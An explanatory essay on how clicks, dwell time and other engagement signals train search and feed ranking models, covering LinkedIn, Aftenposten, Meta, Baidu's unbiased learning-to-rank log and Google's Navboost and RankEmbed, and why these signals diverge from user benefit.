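# Clicks, dwell time and other engagement metrics as training signals, and why they diverge from user benefit

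## What clicks and dwell time record, and how ranking models learn from them

Search engines, social feeds, advertising systems and AI assistants have to guess what a person wants, and they learn to do this largely from logs of what earlier users did. An engagement signal is a logged user action, such as a click, a stay on a page, a reply or a rating, that the system's operator takes as evidence of what the user wants. Operators rely on these signals largely because asking people whether each result helped them takes time and money. Asking can also change how people search, as Fox, Karnawat and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005).

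User benefit is what the user gains from an output, judged by whether it met the user's need and whether the user thinks so on reflection. A user clicks before the output can meet the need, and dwell time is recorded while it is still unclear whether it will. Engagement signals have still been useful for decades because they often correlate with benefit. Problems arise when the two diverge and a system has already learned to maximise the signal.

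### Clicks and the click-through rate

An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Services differ in what they count as a showing. The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten counts one only when an article enters the visible part of the reader's screen (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*). The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, so a page with 120 clicks from 1,000 impressions has a CTR of 12 per cent.

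People click on a title, a picture or a few lines of text before they have seen the item itself. They click because it seems relevant, but also because they are idly curious, misled by a headline, angry at a claim or confused about where a link leads. Items near the top of a page also get extra clicks because more people see them, an effect called position bias. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a 2021 log analysis of a large Japanese news app, in which low-quality articles often had a high click-through rate although readers tended not to finish them.

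The rate has a further weakness that has nothing to do with why people click: it is a fraction, and it rises when the denominator falls. Aftenposten's own experiment is a good illustration. For 34 days from 30 November 2023 the newspaper divided about 58,000 subscribers at random into two groups. One group got the existing feed, which ranked articles by popularity, recency and past CTR. For the other group, a score for personal relevance made up 20 per cent of the ranking. CTR was 0.524 in the first group and 0.601 in the second, a rise of 14.6 per cent. (Both rates look high partly because the analysis left out articles that nobody clicked.)

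Clicks per user, however, rose by only 1.17 per cent, from 11.79 to 11.92, while impressions per user fell by 11.7 per cent, from 22.46 to 19.83. If clicks had not changed, the drop in impressions alone would have raised CTR by about 13 per cent, so roughly nine tenths of the improvement came from people seeing fewer articles. Readers in both groups read just under half of each article they opened, and they spent 105 seconds on it with personalisation and 103 without. Combined with the extra clicks, that amounts to about 35 more seconds of reading per person over the whole test.

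Holzleitner and colleagues interpret the fall in impressions as a sign that readers found what they wanted with less scrolling. They are probably right, since clicks held up and the share of cancelled clicks, where the reader scrolls through less than a tenth of the article or leaves within five seconds, stayed at 1.5 per cent. But a reader who finds the feed dull and closes it early also produces fewer impressions, and an editor with only the CTR could not distinguish the two cases. Recommendations can also gain clicks that other parts of the same site lose. In a 2010 test at Google News, which Holzleitner and colleagues also recount, a new method raised CTR on recommended items by 30 per cent, but the CTR of the site as a whole did not increase.

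### Dwell time and the 30-second rule

Dwell time is how long a user stays on an item after opening it, or on a post while it is on screen. LinkedIn uses both versions. According to a 2020 company explanation quoted by Search Engine Journal, LinkedIn measures time "on the feed" from when at least half of a post is visible, and separately measures time on the content after a click. LinkedIn added dwell time because a click shows only whether a member opened a post, and the member may have gone straight back. A long click is a click followed by a stay above a set threshold, often 30 seconds, and many systems count it as a success.

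Dwell time is better evidence than a click that a page was useful, but people also stay for other reasons. The page may load slowly. The publisher may have put the answer under several screens of padding, or written it so badly that people read it twice. Someone may stay because the page has made them furious, or because they have put the phone down. Conversely, someone who wants a cooking time or a telephone number can find it in five seconds and leave, which the log records as a short click.

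The 30-second threshold goes back to Fox and colleagues, who used a browser plug-in to collect satisfaction ratings from people as they searched and compared the ratings with their behavior. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) credits them with the rule and describes it as the usual one in later work. For the 2014 paper, judges read through search sessions from a commercial engine and marked each click as satisfied or dissatisfied. The 30-second rule misclassifies some of these clicks. One person who had searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, and the judges marked the click as dissatisfied. Another, who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm, spent 19 seconds on an easy page and was satisfied.

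Kim and colleagues fitted separate curves to the dwell times of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks for different types of page, then found the dwell time above which a click was more likely to be satisfied than dissatisfied. This threshold was about 160 seconds for easy text, about 175 for moderate text and over 200 for difficult text. It was about 210 seconds for technical pages and much lower for shopping pages. These figures should not replace the 30-second threshold, because the curves assume equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. The judges had found 82.8 per cent of clicks satisfied, and with that mix the thresholds would be much lower. The labels were also crude, since the team counted any click followed by a reworded query as dissatisfied. The ordering is more useful than the figures because it shows that harder pages need longer visits before dwell time indicates satisfaction.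 LinkedIn's current feed also uses a dwell threshold that depends on the type of post.

### From the log to a ranked list

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole path in a live system with 1.2 billion members. The path has two main stages because no service can examine every post for every visitor in a few hundred milliseconds.

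Retrieval comes first, picking a few hundred or thousand candidates from the whole collection, usually with quick methods. A common one is the dual encoder, which turns the user (or the query) into one vector and each item into another, and matches them by their dot product. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which engineers further train an existing language model on LinkedIn's engagement data, so that its vectors reflect what members respond to. Engagement therefore shapes the list before ranking begins, and a post that retrieval misses cannot appear, however useful it would have been.

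Ranking then scores the candidates and orders them. To train the ranking model, LinkedIn treats each past impression as one example and labels each action 1 if the member took it and 0 if not. The actions include long dwell, likes, comments and shares. An action is labeled 1 regardless of which of half a dozen possible causes led to it. A video service can use minutes watched as the label instead.

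*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that step. Zou and colleagues surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about what they call tolerance, in which curiosity draws someone into an item and they carry on with it after realising that they do not want it. Respondents described this as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration, but most systems would log it as interest. On a video platform with millions of users, the researchers relabelled such events so that the model no longer treated them as full successes, and the share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67 per cent. Coming back is itself an engagement signal, and people also do it from habit, so the trial is stronger evidence that the label matters than that users were better off.

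With labels in hand, the engineers fit a model whose output p is the predicted probability of an action. The usual penalty for a wrong prediction, which LinkedIn uses as well, is binary cross-entropy. For a label y it is

loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

If 120 of 1,000 impressions that look identical to the model led to a click, their total loss is −120 log p − 880 log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a click. The loss is smallest when 120/p = 880/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.12, the click-through rate for that kind of impression. A larger model with more data can estimate this rate for more specific combinations of person and item, but its target is still the click-through rate, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the 120 people were glad they clicked.

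Sampling can distort even that number. LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of the impressions without a click. In the example, that would leave 120 clicks and 88 non-clicks, and the best p would be 0.58. Anyone who samples this way has to scale the predictions back before using them as probabilities.

If only one action matters, the system sorts the candidates by p. Most feeds predict several actions and combine them in a weighted score:

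score = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the probability of action i, predicted from data, and wᵢ is a weight the platform chooses based on what it wants more of. If P(like) is 0.10 with a weight of 1, and P(comment) is 0.02 with a weight of 10, the post scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, and the rarer action adds twice as much to the score as the common one. After scoring, LinkedIn applies further business rules and shows the list. Sorting always yields a top item, so showing nothing (abstention) takes a separate decision.

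LinkedIn tested its new ranking model on live traffic, where time spent rose by 2.10 per cent and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52 per cent. These metrics closely resemble the labels the model was trained to predict. The result is good evidence that predicting engagement better produces more of it, but Hertel and colleagues report no separate measure of benefit to members.

### Two pages compared

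Suppose two pages answer the same query, and a search engine shows each 1,000 times in the same position.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 120 | 80 |
| Long clicks (30 seconds or more) | 60 | 32 |
| People helped | 24 | 48 |

Page A has the higher CTR, 12 per cent against 8, and the higher rate of long clicks, 6 per cent against 3.2. A ranking model trained on either signal puts A first. But B helps twice as many people as A, and it helps three in five of those who open it, compared with one in five for A. The 30-second threshold also misclassifies some people. B helped 48 people but had only 32 long clicks, so at least 16 of the people it helped left within 30 seconds. At least 36 people stayed on A past the threshold without being helped. This could easily happen if A's publisher wrote an enticing title and buried the answer, while B's publisher put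 the answer in the opening line.

Changing the weights cannot put B ahead of A, as long as both weights are positive. With weight w₁ on clicks and w₂ on long clicks, A scores 0.12w₁ + 0.06w₂ and B scores 0.08w₁ + 0.032w₂, so A leads by 0.04w₁ + 0.028w₂. Only a new term can change the order. Suppose the engine could also predict whether a person would say that the page had helped, with probability 0.024 for A and 0.048 for B. With the other two weights set to 1, B moves ahead once the weight on the new term passes 0.068/0.024, or about 2.8. Learning to make this prediction would require asking enough people whether a page had helped them.

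Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar approach for short videos, in which randomly chosen viewers see a one-question survey in the feed about how well a video matches their interests. When the company's earlier rules for inferring interest marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A small model trained on the survey, with the main ranking model's predictions among its inputs, raised this precision to 63.2 per cent. Meta now uses the small model's output in the final scoring formula to boost some videos modestly and demote others. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent, so engagement does not have to fall when a feed gives more weight to stated interest. These are Meta's own figures, and the survey question is narrower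 than benefit, because people can wish they had skipped a video that matches their interests perfectly.

### Three sources of divergence

An engagement signal can diverge from user benefit because the platform measures the signal badly, because the signal measures something other than benefit, or because publishers have adapted to it. These causes require different remedies.

Search engines measure dwell time imprecisely. A search engine sees activity only on its own pages, so it estimates dwell time as the gap between a click and the person's next click or query. The estimate includes any time the person spends answering email in between. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (2014), by Kim, Hassan and colleagues, gives the example of a result for the query "Garfield" with a dwell time of 145 seconds as seen from the search engine and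 40 seconds as seen from the browser. If the person never returns to the engine, it has no dwell time for that click, even though not returning may be the best outcome.

The browser's cleaner measure of dwell time predicted satisfaction less well than the search engine's estimate. On 3,204 clicks, half of them satisfied, a classifier using only the engine's estimate was right 56.8 per cent of the time. One using only the browser's figure was right 50.9 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Satisfied clicks averaged 71.5 seconds on the page and dissatisfied ones 67.9. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a good page often leads people to others through its links, and the engine's rough estimate happens to include the time spent there. When the team added up the time along the whole trail of linked pages, accuracy rose to 60.1 per cent, and with all three measures together it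 reached 67.2 per cent. More precise measurement therefore helps only when it covers the relevant behaviour, and even the best combination of the three measures got about a third of the clicks wrong.

Logging a signal more exactly does not help if the signal measures something other than benefit. Hertel and colleagues found a mild case of this while training LinkedIn's model. A member who stays more than 15 seconds on one post is more likely to do so on the other posts in the same session. They treated this as an engineering problem, because during training the model could rely on labels from the same session that it would not have when serving the feed, and they solved it by shuffling the order of posts within each session. The correlation also means that a long-dwell label partly reflects the member's mood or free time that day.

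Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast reactions such as anger, outrage, fear and envy are more frequent than considered judgement and more alike from person to person. In her view, this makes them easier to predict, so a model trained for accurate prediction will come to favour whatever triggers them. The paper is a theoretical synthesis with no new measurements, and Lerman acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains in dispute. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would operate even if every click and dwell time were recorded correctly.

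Adaptation differs from both of these because the relation between signal and benefit changes after the platform begins to use the signal. If the publisher of page B sees page A ranked first, the obvious response is to write a more enticing title and a longer introduction. B then gets more clicks and longer visits, but people who used to find the answer in the first line have to search for it. Lerman cites work in which social media users shifted how they expressed themselves towards whatever drew engagement. Readers adapt too. Zou and colleagues summarise studies of people who click, like or hide things they have no strong feelings about, in order to steer what the system shows them next.

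Some of the same drift happens without anyone acting strategically, because items that are shown more get more clicks and are then shown even more. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman discusses, participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. A few early leaders pulled far ahead, but they differed between runs of the same set-up, and the songs' quality, measured in a group that didn't see the ranking, was a poor predictor of which ones won. Retraining on fresh logs doesn't fix this or deliberate adaptation, because the earlier ranking produced those logs.

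## Baidu's click logs: correcting clicks for position

Correcting clicks for position is mathematically sound, but it has barely improved rankings in tests on a very large public log from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which researchers have had since 2022. The correction is for position bias, which looks like the easiest fault in click data to repair. If people click on high results partly because they see them more, and an engineer can estimate how much more, then dividing by that amount should remove the effect.

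### Where people look and where they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell students who were using Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second listings (the title, snippet and address of a result) almost equally often, but paid less attention to each listing further down. Only the first five or six listings fitted on the screen without scrolling, and students looked at the rest far less often.

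Students clicked on the first listing much more often than the second, although they had usually seen both. This might have been because Google put the better result first, so the researchers asked judges to compare the listings without the influence of Google's order. In a follow-up with 16 students, they also secretly altered some of the rankings. Where the ranking was unaltered and judges preferred the first listing, students who clicked on just one of the top two chose the first 19 times out of 20. Where judges preferred the second, students still chose the first 5 times out of 7. When the researchers swapped Google's top two results and judges thought the one now on top was worse, it still got 10 clicks, and the other got 7.

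These are small numbers, but they suggest that rank affects clicks in two ways. People are less likely to see a low result, and they are more likely to click a high result they have seen because they trust the search engine's order. Joachims, Granka and colleagues call this second effect trust bias.

Relevance still affected what students clicked. When the researchers reversed the list, the average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03, because students looked further down for something better. They also settled for worse listings than students who saw a good list. A click therefore shows that a listing looked better than the others nearby, but not necessarily that it was good.

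One way to use such clicks is as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, the third probably looked better. Such comparisons matched the judges' preferences 81 per cent of the time, not far below the 90 per cent agreement between judges. But a skipped result always sits above the clicked one, so every comparison favours the lower result. As Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, a model trained on these comparisons tends to reverse the list.

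### The examination model

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel start instead from a simple model of how a click happens. A person first has to look at the result, and the chance of that depends only on its rank. Then the person has to decide to click:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(click if examined)

A ranking model should learn how likely users are to click a result once they have examined it, because their chance of examining it depends on its position, not on the result itself.

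Suppose a result near the top gets 18 clicks from 100 impressions, at a rank that people examine 90 per cent of the time. Its click rate among people who looked at it is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20. A lower result gets 9 clicks from 100 impressions, at a rank that people examine 30 per cent of the time, so its corrected rate is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. The upper result gets twice as many clicks, but the lower one has the higher corrected rate. Counting only visible impressions, as Aftenposten does, removes some of this distortion in advance, but people don't read every listing that appears on screen.

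Averages like these require many impressions of the same result for the same query, and most queries are too rare for that. Inverse propensity weighting avoids the problem by correcting each click individually during training.

### Weighting each click

"Propensity" here means the probability p that people examine the rank where a click occurred, and the method weights each click by 1/p. In the example, clicks on the upper result get a weight of 1.11 and clicks on the lower one get 3.33, so the upper result's 18 clicks become 20 and the lower result's 9 become 30.

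The reason this works is short enough to give in full. Suppose that each result d either is or is not relevant to the person searching, with r(d) = 1 or 0. A good ranking puts relevant results near the top, so let its cost be the sum of their ranks:

cost = Σ rank(d) · r(d)

A log reveals r(d) only for results that people examined. Assume for now that people click on every relevant result they examine and on nothing else. If the old system showed result d at rank k, and people examine that rank with probability pₖ, then the click c(d) equals 1 with probability pₖ · r(d). Dividing each click by pₖ and taking the average gives

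E[ Σ rank(d) · c(d) / pₖ ] = Σ rank(d) · pₖ · r(d) / pₖ = Σ rank(d) · r(d)

The examination probabilities cancel and leave the true loss. Here rank(d) is the position of d in any new ranking the engineer wants to assess, so old logs are enough to estimate how good that ranking would be and to train a model that lowers the loss. Results without a click add nothing to the sum, so the engineer doesn't have to guess whether people rejected or missed them.

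The cancellation fails if p is zero. If the old system never showed a relevant result, there is no click to weight, so the method cannot recover that result. Very small values of p make the estimates noisy, because a single accidental click at a rank that people examine once in 100 searches counts as 100 clicks. Engineers usually set a minimum value for p, which lets some position bias back in but makes the estimates steadier.

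To estimate p, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel swap the top result with one from a random lower rank in a small share of searches. The result stays the same, so under the model any change in its click-through rate comes from the change in rank. If the rate falls from 18 per cent at the top to 6 per cent lower down, people examine the lower rank a third as often. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying every p by the same constant does not change which ranking has the lowest loss. A search engine can sometimes skip the swaps, because its past tests of different rankers will have placed the same result at different ranks.

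People also click on irrelevant results by mistake. The correction still works if, among the results people examine, all relevant ones are equally likely to be clicked and all irrelevant ones share a lower likelihood. The mistakes then distort the estimated loss but don't change which ranking comes out best. In a simulation where about 60 per cent of clicks were on irrelevant results, the corrected model still beat the uncorrected one.

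It also did well with real users. On a search engine for scientific articles, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel trained rankers with and without the correction on 21 days of logs containing about 7,200 clicks, then mixed both rankers' results in one list to see whose results people chose. The corrected ranker won 95 queries against the uncorrected one, lost 60 and tied 102.

### Baidu's public log

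Most tests of such methods have been simulations. Researchers take results that experts have graded and generate artificial clicks on them, often with the same examination model that the correction assumes. Success in such a test confirms the mathematics, but real people may not behave as the model assumes.

*A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2022) released a log of more than 1.2 billion Baidu search sessions from April 2022. The log records the queries, the titles and snippets of the results, their positions, and users' clicks, dwell times and scrolling. Baidu replaced the words with private codes to protect its users. Experts separately graded 397,572 query-result pairs on a five-step scale, which *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) lists as bad, fair, good, excellent and perfect.

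Researchers can therefore train on the clicks and test on the grades. The dataset's creators tried this with four correction methods, and overall none did significantly better than a model trained on raw clicks.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that first experiment. A random ordering of the test results scored higher than every model tested. The creators had also taken their figures for position bias from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's log, and placeholder entries made up about a fifth of the data.

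For the reproduction, Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and trained on about 1.8 million sessions. They estimated position bias in four ways, three of which relied on results that had appeared at several ranks. The four estimates were broadly similar and showed that Baidu's users strongly favour the top of the page, so there was a real bias for the methods to correct.

They then compared six correction methods with three models trained on raw clicks, tuning each one and running it five times. Two of the six were versions of inverse propensity weighting. Another was the two-tower model, which is common in industry. It learns one score for the result and another for its rank, and adds them to predict a click, but uses only the result's score to order results. A fourth method, regression EM, alternates between estimating which results people examined and which ones were relevant.

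The table shows some of the results, all obtained with text features from a language model that the team trained. Click-prediction loss is the cross-entropy described in the previous section, measured on clicks not used in training. DCG@10 (discounted cumulative gain) adds up credit for the top ten results based on their expert grades, with less credit for lower positions.

| Ranking method | Click-prediction loss (lower is better) | DCG@10 on expert grades (higher is better) |
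|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 6.69 |
| Single results, raw clicks | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Single results, two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Single results, regression EM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Single results, inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| LambdaRank, raw clicks | – | 8.23 |
| LambdaRank, with a position correction | – | 8.22 |
| BM25, no clicks | – | 9.54 |

All three corrections for models trained on single results improved click prediction, but none changed the expert score by more than about 0.11. Switching to LambdaRank, a training loss based on the relative order of results, raised the expert score by almost 0.7 without any correction. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s that uses no clicks, beat every click-trained model. Hager and colleagues also trained models on clicks with BM25 scores as one of the inputs, but the best of these reached only 7.81, well below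 BM25 alone.

The team also trained six language models from scratch on a larger part of the log. The two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse propensity weighting lowered it in both versions, from 7.25 to 6.30 and from 8.48 to 7.45. The best of the six, at 8.48, was trained on whole lists of raw clicks. *Overview of the NTCIR-17 Unbiased Learning to Rank Evaluation 2 (ULTRE-2) Task*, by Niu, Mao and colleagues, describes a shared task on the same log that had similar results. According to Hager and colleagues, a correction method in that task beat a model trained on single results but only marginally beat one trained on whole lists.

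### Why better click prediction did not improve the rankings

Part of the explanation is that clicks depend on a result's rank as well as the result itself. A model that learns how much people favour the top of the page will therefore predict clicks better, even if it learns nothing new about the results. But ranking uses only the part of the model that scores the results, and that part may be no better than before.

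Hager and colleagues consider several possible reasons why the expert scores stayed almost flat, but they don't settle on one. Position bias was clearly present. User behaviour is probably more complicated than the examination model assumes, but earlier studies found that correcting for position still helped somewhat in such cases.

A mismatch between the training and test data seems a more promising explanation. The models learned from results that Baidu's ranker had already placed in the top ten, most of which were presumably reasonable. The experts also graded results drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, including many that were presumably poor. A model trained only on the first page has few poor results to learn from, whereas BM25 gives a lower score to any result that lacks the words in the query. This would help explain BM25's lead, though nobody has tested it directly. The queries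 differed too, with fewer than one in 1,000 of the training queries appearing in the expert set.

Baidu's existing ranker may also have been too good, placing results too consistently for the correction to work well, though Hager and colleagues thought this unlikely because their four estimates of position bias agreed. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines this problem for two-tower models, which can separate rank from relevance only if their training data includes the same result, or results with similar features, at different ranks. If the model learns a separate relevance score for every pair of query and result, a ranker that always puts each result in the same place doesn't provide that variety.

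Variety alone is not always enough, however. *Unidentified and Confounded?* shows that when the click model is wrong, its errors can correlate with the old ranker's choices and bias what the model learns about relevance. The old ranker would have no such effect if the click model were exactly right, but real click models are unlikely to be, so this bias remains a plausible contributor.

### Has the result held?

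Later work on Baidu's log has raised the scores, but they are still below BM25's. *RewardRank* (2025), which trains on whether people clicked on anything in a list, reaches a DCG@10 of 8.42. LambdaRank reaches 8.23, and Hager and colleagues had already reached 8.48 with a language model trained on raw clicks.

*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) comes much closer to BM25 by training on how far down the page each person looked instead of on clicks. Ma first repeated one of the uncorrected models from the 2024 study and got 7.51, against the original 7.55. The new method infers how far each person looked from the time each result spent on screen. In Ma's model, people keep looking until the best result so far stands out enough from what they expect of the page, or until the page looks too poor to be worth more effort. How far they look is therefore evidence about all the results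 they passed, including those they didn't click.

With the same features and about 1.4 million training sessions, a model trained on single clicks scored 7.60 and the one trained on depth scored 9.10. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the click model in the comparison counted every unclicked result as a failure, including those people had not seen. Still, the gap is far larger than any gain from position correction in the 2024 study, and it suggests that the log contains information about relevance that training on clicks leaves out.

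None of this overturns the 2024 finding that correcting for position brings little or no reliable gain on the expert grades. But that finding covers only Baidu, and the correction did help in the trial on scientific articles. The existing ranker in that trial used weights set by hand, so there may have been more room to improve it. The trial also measured success by users' choices rather than experts' judgments.

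### What a corrected click measures

Even a perfect correction would recover only the chance that people click a result they have seen. This measures how attractive the listing is, and an attractive listing can lead to a false or useless page. When two results appear in the same position, as pages A and B did in the previous section, the correction divides both click rates by the same number, so page A still ranks first although it helped fewer people.

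The proof that mistaken clicks do no harm doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every irrelevant result attracts them at the same rate. A misleading title raises the rate for one result, and correcting for position preserves that advantage. In the follow-up to the eye-tracking study, comparisons drawn from clicks matched the judges' view of the listings 83 per cent of the time and their view of the pages 78 per cent of the time. This hints at the gap between listing and page, but the study was too small to establish the difference.

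People who favour training on clicks can reply that expert grades are a proxy too. One task in the eye-tracking study was to find the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. An expert who sees only the query "michael jordan" might reasonably give top grades to pages about the basketball player, which would be useless to that searcher. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel argue that an expert has to guess what everyone who typed the same query wanted, while the person clicking knows what they want. Hager and colleagues add that a search may be personalised or part of a longer series of queries, and fixed grades may not reflect that context.

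This is a fair objection to treating BM25's 9.54 as proof that it serves Baidu's users best. Ma also cautions that BM25's lead shows agreement with the experts, not necessarily with what searchers wanted. But the objection does not show that corrected clicks serve users better. Hager and colleagues would like clicks and expert grades for the same queries, which would at least show how much of the disagreement comes from the mismatch in the data. To tell whether the experts or the clicks are closer to what people needed, researchers would also need satisfaction ratings from the searchers, like those Fox and colleagues collected.

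## Google Search: ranking and retrieval trained on clicks

Google trains much of its search ranking on clicks, although one of its ranking engineers told colleagues that clicks are the wrong thing to aim for. It also has human raters grade results, and uses their grades to interpret clicks and correct some of the errors that clicks introduce. Baidu's public log let researchers compare clicks with expert grades, whereas Google trains its systems on both.

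Most of what outsiders know about how Google Search uses clicks comes from an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought against Google in October 2020. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]*, a public list of the trial exhibits, includes dozens of internal Google presentations and emails. The presentations used here have long passages redacted and date from 2016 to 2020, so Google may have changed the systems since. Later exhibits include notes of calls between Google engineers, the company's lawyers and an outside expert. One call took place in January 2025, when Google was resisting proposals to make it share data with competitors.

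### Navboost, a table of past clicks

Navboost counts how often people click on each page for each query. The US Department of Justice's notes, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), describe it as a lookup table built from the most recent 13 months of searches. Google logs searches and clicks, then adds the clicks to the entry for that query and page, with separate counts by location and device type. When someone types the same query again, Google looks up the counts and adjusts the pages' scores. Navboost is one of more than 100 raw signals Google uses in ranking.

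The split by location matters for a query such as "football scores". With invented figures, part of the table might look like this:

| Page | Clicks from phones in the US | Clicks from phones in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| American football scores | 70,000 | 2,000 |
| Premier League scores | 8,000 | 60,000 |

A single worldwide count would put American football first for everyone. With separate counts, Navboost can favour a different page in each country without analysing what the pages are about. Google also uses the table in reverse, to find the queries that led people to a given page.

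Eric Lehman, who had worked on ranking at Google, called Navboost a memorisation system when he testified in September 2023. He explained that it stores whether people clicked on a particular page for a particular query (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings*, 2023). It can change scores a lot for common queries, where it has plenty of evidence, but only slightly for rare ones. A rare query may have only three clicks, perhaps all from the United States when the person now searching is in Australia.

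Google has not published the formula, but statisticians have a standard way of being cautious with small counts, which is to mix them with an average:

adjusted rate = (clicks + k · m) / (impressions + k)

Here m is the usual click-through rate, and a larger k means it takes more impressions to move a page's score away from m. Suppose m = 0.10 and k = 100. A page with 3 clicks from 5 impressions and a page with 6,000 clicks from 10,000 impressions both have a raw rate of 0.60, but the first scores 13/105, or about 0.12, and the second scores 6,010/10,100, or about 0.60.

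A system that memorises past clicks is also slow to respond to news. When the judge asked how Google would handle a sudden interest in Taylor Swift's relationship with a football player, Lehman said that older techniques still find pages containing the right words, even if some are out of date. Google adds one component that favours recent pages and another that reacts quickly to the first clicks on a topic. These were not enough when COVID arrived, and Google had to rush to update its systems.

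### RankEmbed, which generalises from clicks

Lehman testified that for the previous 10 or 15 years most of Google's work with clicks had gone into systems that generalise. If people behaved much the same way in 300 similar cases, such a system predicts the same behaviour in the 301st, even if nobody has typed that query before. When the judge asked, Lehman said click data had helped Google develop these systems.

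RankEmbed is one of them. According to the notes of Nayak's call, it is a dual encoder, the kind of model LinkedIn uses to retrieve posts. It matches queries with pages by the dot product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.8, 0.6), page A is (0.9, 0.4) and page B is (0.1, 0.9), then page A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 and page B scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62, so A comes first. Such models are fast because a search engine can compute the page vectors in advance and encode only the query when someone searches. They can also match a page that shares no words with the query, if training has led them to place the two close together.

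Engineers commonly train a dual encoder on pairs taken from a log. A query and a page that someone clicked form a positive pair. For each one, the engineers sample some other pages as negatives, often the pages that people clicked for other queries in the same training batch. The model then has to pick out the clicked page, and its loss is

loss = −log [ exp(q·d⁺) / ( exp(q·d⁺) + Σ exp(q·d⁻) ) ]

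where q is the query's vector, d⁺ is the clicked page's and each d⁻ is a negative's. Suppose someone clicked on page A, and the negatives are page B and a page C that scores −0.22. The fraction is 2.61/(2.61 + 1.86 + 0.80), or about 0.50, and the loss is 0.70. If training raises A's score to 2 and lowers B's to 0, the fraction becomes 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. Over millions of pairs, this moves queries towards the pages people clicked and away from the rest.

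Randomly chosen negatives soon become too easy, so engineers often add harder ones, such as pages that ranked well but got no click. These can mislead the model, because the loss treats an unclicked page as a wrong answer even if nobody scrolled down to it or its snippet had already answered the question.

The public notes describe RankEmbed's data as a sample from a single month of searches, but they do not explain how Google chose its positive and negative examples or which loss it used. A September 2025 court opinion, as quoted in Hobo's *How Human Quality Raters Are Used*, instead lists two main sources for RankEmbed and its later version, RankEmbedBERT: a share of 70 days of search logs, with the percentage missing, and scores from human raters. Slides published by the US Department of Justice (2023) also list click logs and rating data among RankEmbedBERT's training material.

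The month and the 70 days may refer to different versions of the model, but outsiders can't check this. Either way, RankEmbed can learn from a much shorter period than Navboost because a click on one page also changes how the model scores similar pages and queries, whereas in Navboost it changes only one entry in the table. A faster search product based on RankEmbed also supplies Google's Gemini app with material for grounding its answers.

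### Unseen pages and rare queries

A page that Google has never shown for a query has no clicks for that query, so Navboost has no data that could raise its ranking, however good the page is. The page can't get any clicks until Google shows it. Correcting for position bias can't help, because there are no clicks to correct.

A dual encoder partly avoids this problem because it can compute a vector for a new page from its text. But it learned what a good match looks like from pages that earlier systems showed. An unfamiliar kind of page may never appear as a positive example in training but may still appear as a negative one, which trains the model to move the page's vector further from the query's.

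Nayak described a milder version of this loop on the call. An early Google signal measured click-through rate, or how often people clicked a link relative to how often they saw it. Engineers found that it had position bias. For a query such as "currency conversion", a ranking that used the signal would keep the first link on top even if the second was just as good. An engineer developed a version that accounted for position. Redactions hide the names of both signals and any figures on how much the change helped.

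Rare queries get too few clicks to learn from, even when Google has shown the right pages. According to Lehman, Google's queries follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few queries are very common and a great many are rare. A reasonable model, he said, is that the chance of having seen an incoming query before grows with the logarithm of the number of past queries. Under that model, going from 100 billion past queries to 200 billion raises the chance by the same number of percentage points as going from one billion to two billion.

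The court found that Navboost's 13 months of data were equivalent to more than 17 years of the data that Microsoft's search engine Bing receives, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025). Google's log is therefore about 16 times as large over the same period, or four doublings. Lehman described diminishing returns while answering questions from Google's lawyer, and his account suited the company's argument that extra data matters less than the plaintiffs claimed. Four more doublings could still matter a good deal to a smaller rival, depending on how many points each one adds.

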